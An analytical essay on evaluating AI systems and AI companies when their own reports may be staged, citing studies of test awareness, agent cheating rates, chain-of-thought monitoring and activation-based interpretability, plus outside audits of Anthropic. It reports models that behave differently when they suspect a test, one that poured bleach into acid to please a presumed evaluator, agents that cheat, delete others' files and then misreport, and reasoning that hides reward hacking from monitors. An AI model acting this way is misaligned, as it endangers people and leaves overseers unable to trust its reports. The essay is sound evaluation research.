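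The models chose the harmful action in 14% of the chat episodes about an imagined robot and 47% of the simulator episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%. It refused to light a candle under a curtain in all 20 chat episodes but lit it in all ten simulator episodes. Asking this model what a robot should do would have revealed very little about how it controls one. All of the increase came from the three models with public weights. The other three, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase.

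Alt also checked whether the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested this and in 39% of the rest. The other two models with public weights also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test, by 13 percentage points for Kimi K3 and 6 for Qwen3.8-27B. Alt writes that if the pattern holds more generally, tests in simulation will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

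But Alt also concludes that evaluation awareness does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash considered mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases toxic chlorine gas. It suspected a simulated test and reasoned that refusing might be the correct response. It then decided that the evaluator probably wanted the chemicals mixed, and it poured them.

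The mix of settings also explains much of the difference between 24% and 39%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test in about half of its chat episodes, where it almost never chose the harmful action. When it controlled a robot step by step, it suspected a test in 19% of episodes and acted unsafely in 64%. Alt's counts for each setting imply that the rates would have been about 28% and 37% even if suspicion had made no difference within any setting, which leaves only 5 or 6 of the 15 points for suspicion to explain.

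The experiment by OpenAI and Apollo is therefore better evidence that suspicion changes behavior. SayDo shows that the effect is not always large, and that its direction depends on what the model infers the evaluator wants.

### Cars that were clean in the laboratory

The closest corporate parallel is Volkswagen's defeat device, software that made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an official emissions test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law by using it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

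The laboratory instruments measured the exhaust correctly, and testing another thousand cars the same way would have produced the same reassuring average. The problem came to light after researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads, in effect measuring an Evaluation Differential for each car.

Volkswagen's engineers designed its software to behave differently during emissions tests. A language model could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good conduct mainly in situations that resemble tests. The difference in intent matters for deciding whom to punish, but in both cases the evaluator has to measure behavior under conditions closer to ordinary use.

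### Picking the best result

A company can also mislead by choosing which results the public sees, without changing how its product behaves. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model gets a score based on the votes, and a high ranking is valuable publicity.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of their models on the leaderboard and could publish only the version they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They could not see these versions' scores, so they could not calculate how much either company gained.

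Picking the highest score helps even if all the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of one model, and random variation typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. On average, the best copy will score about 20 points above the model's true level. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also simulated entering more versions, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

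LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the identical copies was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can discard its unlucky scores benefits from that noise. LMArena also wrote that any developer could submit as many private versions as it liked, subject to capacity. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

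Some of the gain from private testing may be real. The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as saying that if testing before release helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing." By that standard, a developer that tries several versions and sells the one people like best has improved its product. New votes on the chosen version would show how much of its lead was luck.

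But developers can also use the votes and prompts they collect to improve only a model's leaderboard score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely resembles the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and felt disadvantaged by it. This affiliation, which they disclosed, is a reason to be cautious about their interpretation. It matters less for the count of private versions, because the leaderboard's operators could have corrected that count from their own records.

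Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place on LMArena. Meta released a different version to the public, which lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. Meta had labeled its entry as experimental, but many users assumed it was the same model as the public release. LMArena said the entry appeared to be optimized for human approval.

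Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit." The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun's senior position at Meta makes the admission credible, but he was about to start his own company and had less to lose than an executive who was staying.

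The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. As of April 2026, a developer that publishes a score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This prevents the kind of confusion Llama 4 caused, but a score can still be lucky even when the tested and released models are identical.

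### When good conduct is cheap

A party may behave well in a test only because it has little reason to misbehave. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* studied this by having GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play chess and noughts and crosses against a computer. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it properly. The models cheated less when they had a workable honest alternative, and more as the drawbacks of that alternative grew. These preliminary findings from simple games suggest that a model's honesty on an easy task is weak evidence of its honesty on a task it can't finish within the rules.

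Cheating on a low-stakes task is more informative than honesty on one. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that such a model may behave worse when more is at stake. This is plausible, because a model that cheats when it has little to gain will presumably also cheat when it has more to gain. But an evaluator can't assume that a model that is honest on a low-stakes task will stay honest when the stakes are higher.

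An AI company risks almost nothing by volunteering for an outside test it expects to pass. An unsafe company would also volunteer if the test didn't cover its weakness. Volunteering becomes informative when the company cannot predict the result and has agreed in advance to publish it.

### What makes behavior informative

Surprise inspections help because a party cannot stage its conduct for an inspection it does not recognize. Suppose model A misbehaves in 5% of all runs, while model B misbehaves in 5% of the runs it recognizes as tests and 25% of the others. Both models behave well in 95% of recognized tests, so even a thousand well-behaved runs of that kind would not help an evaluator tell them apart. In runs that look like ordinary work, A behaves well 95% of the time and B 75%, so each well-behaved run favors A by a likelihood ratio of about 1.27. If the runs are independent, twenty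 well-behaved runs in a row give a ratio of about 113.

Unannounced rechecks apply the same principle to auditors. With models, surprise depends mostly on making the test resemble ordinary use. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one and wrote the instructions the way a busy colleague might. In the final version, the models' visible reasoning suggested suspicion in 19% of the episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of those with step-by-step control. Some models showed little of their reasoning, so the true rates could be higher.

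Long records help because rare misconduct seldom appears in a short test. If a model does something harmful in one task out of a thousand, a test of 100 tasks will miss it about 90% of the time. A record of 3,000 tasks has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. Faking good conduct for years is also expensive for a company, especially if that conduct costs it sales.

Records from ordinary use have their own weaknesses. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. The organizers gathered the reports from public posts and used a language model to classify them, but did not verify the events. About 79% of the reports involved negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% involved severe harm. Nobody knows how many tasks the same users ran without incident, so an evaluator can't turn these counts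 into rates. A popular model could collect more reports than a worse one that fewer people use.

Outside tests do measure how often AI agents cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes such a measure for ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

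The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
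| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The developers did not choose the scenarios or decide which results to publish. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass this test. But this means readers can't examine the items to judge whether each counts as cheating or how realistic it is.

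The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is probably too large to be chance. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on the tasks and the definition of cheating. The AI Security Institute measured cheating in tests of hacking ability and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between them could be chance. Both models are older than the OpenAI models in the table, so it is unclear how much of the gap between them and GPT-6.2 Astra comes from better models and how much from different tests.

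The institute also asked the models afterward whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Recording what the models did was more informative on this point than asking them.

But Gray Swan's rates, like the institute's, describe how models behave in tests. A model could score well because it rarely cheats, or because it recognizes test scenarios and cheats elsewhere. Even an accurate ranking of models in tests could therefore differ from their ranking in use. Finding out whether GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate also holds for customers would require checking a large sample of their ordinary tasks for the same kinds of cheating.

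## What does evidence not written for the evaluator add?

An evaluator who can't rely on a party's statements and suspects that its behavior is staged can look for material that the party didn't produce for an evaluator. For a language model, this is the internal activity that produces its answers, and for a company, it is the emails, contracts and memos that staff wrote to each other. Such material is less influenced by the hope of a good verdict, but it can be hard to interpret, and somebody usually chose which parts to show.

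### Checking a denial from the inside

While a language model processes text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activations carry the information the model uses to choose its next words, but people can't read them directly.

Researchers can use a model's activations to look for a single concept. They collect activations from cases where they know whether the concept is present, fit a simple formula called a classifier to separate the two groups, and apply it to new cases. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, used classifiers to check whether models lie when they deny being conscious. They trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Some copies of each question came with an instruction to always answer yes, or always no,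 so the classifier had to learn what the model treats as true and not just which word it is about to produce.

The researchers then asked Qwen3-32B 51 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" The model gave "Yes" an average probability of 16%, and the most accurate classifier gave it 9%. For the same questions about humans, both figures were 98%. When the instructions forced the model to say yes, it claimed consciousness almost every time, but that classifier's figure stayed below 35%. The other two classifiers largely followed the forced answer, so an evaluator can't assume that every classifier of this kind distinguishes what a model believes from what it says.

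The classifier result suggests that the models were not lying, but they could still be mistaken, because training that makes a model deny consciousness could also make it treat the denial as true.

### Translating activations into text

A classifier finds only what researchers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method that Anthropic developed. It works as follows:

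1. The researchers take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. Another modified copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild the numbers more accurately.

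The pair is first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The pairs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8 on reconstruction, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

The verbalizer gains nothing by making the model look good, which is the main advantage over asking the model. But its training doesn't directly reward accuracy either, so a description can contain false details as long as the reconstructor can still use it.

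### Signs that a model recognized a test

Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves, and Anthropic used the method to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognized one without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translations showed signs of recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test, and under 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

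Conversations on Claude's website differ from coding tasks in many ways, so they are not the ideal comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined 50 records of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding and found signs of recognition in two (4%), both conversations about designing tests. The gap between tests and ordinary work therefore remains when both involve code, though 50 records is a small sample.

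The percentages also depend on how the researchers counted. They translated 50 randomly chosen points in each response and counted the whole response if a single translation referred to a test. If such references occurred independently, a rate of 0.6% per translation would lead to 26% of responses being counted. References probably cluster in some responses, so the true rate per translation may be higher. The 26% does not mean that the model was 26% sure it was being tested. One translation that counted only described the text as consistent with the benchmark's format, which a model could notice without concluding that anyone was grading it.

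Nobody can observe directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect its suspicion. Rewriting test questions to sound like ordinary requests lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged in all eleven tests. Adding an internal signal associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting the signal lowered it. Even *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, accepts that these checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between testing and real use. The measure is best used to compare one test with another. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure detected recognition less often than the model stated it, apparently because the 50 points usually missed the passage where the model said so.

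### How accurate are the translations?

The translations often contain false details. In one example, the verbalizer produced the false claim that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". General themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more often true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, and claims about the model's thinking may be wrong at a different rate.

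The verbalizer might also infer what a model is thinking from the surrounding text, as any reader could. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test that counts against this. Researchers trained versions of a model to hint at different secret words without saying them. The same verbalizer produced three different answers when given activations from three versions reading identical text. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations drew on the verbalizer's own processing instead of the studied model's. An evaluator should therefore treat a translation as a lead that needs confirmation.

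In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. They referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, also showed that the model relied more on its own earlier calculation than on the tool. The model's report was misleading about where the answer came from, and only the internal evidence gave any indication of why.

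### Changing the internals and asking again

Researchers can also alter a model's activations, which is called steering, and see whether its self-report changes. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt tried this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). They used features, which are directions in the model's activations. Other software had identified these features and labeled them with descriptions such as playing a character or "Acts of deception and dishonesty".

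As in the experiment with two older Claude models, Berg and colleagues directed the model's attention to itself, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. It said yes in 96% of 50 trials with several of these features turned down, and in 16% with them turned up. The model claimed to be conscious more often when it was less inclined to pretend, which is the opposite of what most people would expect, so the researchers suggest that it may be role-playing when it denies experience rather than when it affirms it.

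They also gave the model general-knowledge questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, so the features do seem related to honesty. But this doesn't show which answer about consciousness is honest. Kaiser and Enderby propose that the features track compliance with the developer's training. If so, turning them down would change the model's belief about itself without revealing one it had been hiding.

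Berg and colleagues considered a similar explanation. They found that the same changes did not make the model more likely to produce violent or sexual content, which it would also have learned to avoid. This counts against a general weakening of what it learned in training. The changes could still have had a narrower effect on what the model has learned to say about itself, and they accept that they can't exclude partial unlearning. They also acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this internally as role-play, and that features for role-play would not detect such imitation.

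Steering might also just make a model more likely to say yes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points to this problem in experiments that ask models whether someone has altered their activations. That tendency probably doesn't explain Berg and colleagues' result, because the same steering produced no claims of experience after other openings, such as an instruction to write about Roman history. Their experiment shows that the model's answer depends on the opening and on these features, but not which answer is true.

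Steering is more useful when researchers know what the right answer is. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey in which researchers inserted the activation pattern for a known concept and asked the model about its internal state. The strongest Claude models detected the concept about 20% of the time under favorable conditions, and almost never reported one when nothing had been inserted. A tendency to say yes could lead a model to report a change correctly, but wouldn't help it name the right concept. The models therefore seem to have some access to their own states, although they missed most of the insertions.

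### Reports that follow the examples

A correct self-report can still come from the surrounding text instead of the model's internal state. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad tested this with three small open models. He found the internal directions for joy, anger, fear and calm in each, and recorded how the model answered questions when steered toward each emotion. He then asked the unsteered model how it would answer if steered toward joy, for example. In some runs, the prompt also contained four example answers from a different emotion, such as anger.

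If a model could predict how joy would affect it, the angry examples should not have changed its report. Instead, all three models' reports moved toward the wrong emotion. The shift, measured by shared vocabulary, was modest. The reports moved about 14% of the way from an exact match with the right emotion's answers to an exact match with the wrong emotion's answers for Llama, about 9% for Gemma and about 6% for Qwen. The shift fell to about zero when the researchers had the models first state correctly which emotion the examples came from.

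An important limitation of the experiment is that the model was never in the state it was describing. It was answering a hypothetical question, so relying on the examples was fairly sensible. A model that is actually in a state might describe it better. But the result shows why one accurate report is not enough. An evaluator should also vary the examples while keeping the internal state fixed, then vary the state while keeping the examples fixed, to see whether the report changes with the examples or the state.

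*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a simple setting in which models learned to make choices according to fixed preferences. Some models then described those preferences accurately without being trained to. These models represented the preferences in the same parts of the network that seemed to produce the self-reports, which suggests that the choices and the descriptions had a common cause. The method could distinguish groups of accurate models from groups of inaccurate ones, but it could not judge a single model, and the study covered only one model family.

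According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked its testers to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. This is good advice, but the request is also a self-report, and safety researchers would probably approve of it.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is something between a self-report and internal activity. Like a self-report, it is made of words, but the model uses it to work through the task, and developers normally try to score only the final result. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring this reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

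The reasoning becomes less trustworthy if training rewards it directly. A model that scores better when its reasoning looks well behaved may learn to keep misbehaving while leaving out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI had seen this happen in earlier experiments and adopted a policy against grading the reasoning. However, its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company did so by mistake when training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss in how informative their reasoning was, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake that affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

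OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence than its reassurance, but the finding still suggests that limited grading doesn't necessarily make the reasoning useless.

Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody grades it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions, and scored only the outputs. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the instructions asked for correct programs but the model earned the reward only if its program failed some of the tests.

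By the end of training, the models did what the reward favored in 87% of cases on average. Another model that checked their reasoning for signs of this flagged only 18% of those cases. Some answers were three times longer than the limit, even though the reasoning behind them was mostly about how to stay within it. The models kept reasoning about their instructions while learning to produce whatever earned the reward. Ordinary training rarely contradicts the instructions so consistently, so the problem may be milder in practice.

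Training can also make reasoning more informative. Yan and Hewitt used a language model to infer from the training records what the reward favored, then added its description to the prompt during training. This raised their two measures of how well the monitor worked by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a different method substantially restored informative reasoning in models that had lost it and improved it in the others.

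### Court records and leaked documents

A company's internal records can show what its leaders knew or intended when they made a public statement. In a lawsuit, each side generally has to hand over relevant documents, including ones that hurt its own case, and its opponent chooses which to show the court. These exhibits are therefore a biased sample too, but each side's choices partly offset the other's.

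Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, made many such records public. Musk accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). One exhibit listed by The Verge (2026) is an email Altman sent Musk in June 2015, before OpenAI existed. It proposes a lab that would develop general AI for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the version of the future "that seems the safest". The email supports OpenAI's public claim that safety was part of its original purpose. But Altman was writing to a wealthy potential backer who had warned publicly about AI, so he had a reason to emphasize safety in private too.

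Documents contradicted Musk's testimony too, and OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly showed them at trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, spoke of concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury sided with Altman, but its verdict on Musk's legal claims doesn't settle whether either man was generally truthful.

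A leak led to a sharper contradiction. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose company shares they had already earned. Altman said publicly that he had not known about this threat. Days later, Vox published company documents from 2023 that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back such shares.

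The documents are strong evidence that the terms existed and that Altman could have known about them. They don't prove that he knew, because executives sometimes sign papers without reading every clause. They also don't contradict his other claim, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. The company apologized and released most former employees from the promise.

### Who is free to speak

A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticize a former employer. It filters out bad news before it reaches outsiders and leaves the good news. Outsiders may not know this is happening, since OpenAI's agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed.

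Non-disparagement terms can greatly reduce what an evaluator learns from former employees' silence. Suppose that ten people have left a company. If it had a serious safety problem, each would know and have a 10% chance of speaking out, and if it had no problem, nobody would report one. The chance that at least one person would reveal a real problem is about 65%. An evaluator who thought there was a 30% chance of a problem, and heard nothing, could lower that estimate to 13%. If non-disparagement terms cut each person's chance of speaking out to 1%, silence would lower the estimate only to 28%. An evaluator should therefore ask what former employees have signed before treating their silence or praise as reassuring.

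Legal protection makes it safer for whistleblowers to report wrongdoing or danger inside their own organization. Outsiders are then more likely to hear about a real problem, and can take more reassurance from silence. But employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter in June 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

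California's SB 53, the 2025 transparency law that Anthropic endorsed, partly fills this gap. It forbids large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no other law. It covers reports to the authorities or managers but not to journalists, so the public may still not learn of the danger.

Whistleblowers may have a grudge or a new job at a competitor, and may have seen only one part of the company. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to the documents they bring than to their opinion of their former managers.

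### When the party expects to be read

Evidence not written for the evaluator loses value if the company or model producing it learns that someone will read it and changes it accordingly. In the American government's antitrust case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that the company had trained employees to avoid creating evidence that could be used against it. It had also let many internal chats delete themselves after a day. The absence of damaging messages in Google's files was therefore weak evidence that its staff had never discussed anything damaging. An AI company that expects lawsuits has the same reason to hold sensitive conversations by phone.

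Models could come to hide things in a similar way without any such plan. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a classifier detects deception in its activations. The model might become more honest, or training might move the same information into a form that the classifier misses. Either change would lower the number of alarms, so the developer could not tell from that number which had happened.

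There is also evidence that internal activity is harder to disguise than words. In one experiment, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI investigator with access to translations of the model's activations discovered the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Training the model to hide the motive in conversation had left traces of it in the activations. But most attempts still failed, and the training had never rewarded the model for hiding the motive from this method.

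## How much do outside reviewers of AI companies add?

Lawsuits and leaks expose a company's internal records only occasionally, and often years after the events. A company can also show its records to an outside reviewer, who then tells the public how well the records support the company's claims. The reviewer's agreement is useful evidence only if the reviewer would probably have disagreed had the company been wrong. A reviewer who sees too little, or who can't publish negative findings, might appear to agree even when the company is wrong.

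METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports under changing terms. In March 2026 it assessed an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and thought that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026). METR published further reviews in May, October and November. Each time it agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's case.

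### A sound conclusion with weak support

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. A model that could do research without people might, for example, help build stronger AI before anyone knew how to control it. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

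Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. If a negative answer meant that the model could not do some research task, the mistake favored the company's conclusion, though it may have been unintentional.

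A small survey can miss substantial disagreement even when everyone surveyed gives the same answer. Suppose a company asks 15 employees whether a model could do their jobs, and all of them say no. If 18% of the whole staff would have said yes, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting 15 negative answers.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work. Six months later, this became the main point of disagreement.

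On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have left out that Anthropic's own argument had not persuaded METR.

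METR had some material that the public lacked. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence carried over from the March review: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published the updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review therefore seems to have prompted some corrections in addition to giving a verdict.

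### A review that Anthropic could have blocked

The October review covered the misalignment part of the August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal copy of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

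That last admission makes their agreement much weaker evidence, because they might have reached the same verdict if the risk had been higher. Their criticisms are more informative. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have had too favorable an impression, even if every sentence in it was true.

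Anthropic had the right to veto this review. It did not do so or redact anything, but a veto can make the published reviews misleading as a group even if each one is unaltered. Suppose reviewers write ten reports on a company, three of them damning, and the company blocks two of the damning ones. The public then sees eight reports, only one of them damning. An evaluator who doesn't know how many reviews the company commissioned can't correct for this.

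Reviewers might also soften their criticism to avoid a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they made minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to Anthropic's comments and changed none of their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for that, but reviewers who were afraid to offend the company would be unlikely to call its case far from adequate.

### Better access and more redactions

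METR put much more effort into its next investigation, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, which is roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

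*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models itself. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered that figure very uncertain.

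The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the 1.4 figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

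The investigation also illustrates METR's earlier complaint about staff surveys. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Employees can speed up more than the company's overall progress does, since a quickly written experiment may still wait days for computing power. But anyone who had used the polls to estimate the company's rate of progress would have been badly wrong, however sincere the employees were.

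On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

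The threshold is a factor of two, so a small difference in wording matters a great deal. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

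If an estimate is 1.97 and the true value is equally likely to be above or below it, the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is a little under half. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high lowers that chance but doesn't make it negligible. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the doubt about it. This omission is shading, whether or not anyone intended it, and outsiders know about it only because METR could read both versions.

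### What readers can't see

METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk in November, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most useful in reaching its findings. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, though METR could say that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

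These terms are better for readers than a secret veto, because readers know that something is missing and roughly where. But METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. So readers can't check the judgments that another expert would be most likely to dispute.

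Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is reasonable, since METR was investigating what makes AI research go faster and a detailed account might help other companies speed up their own, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

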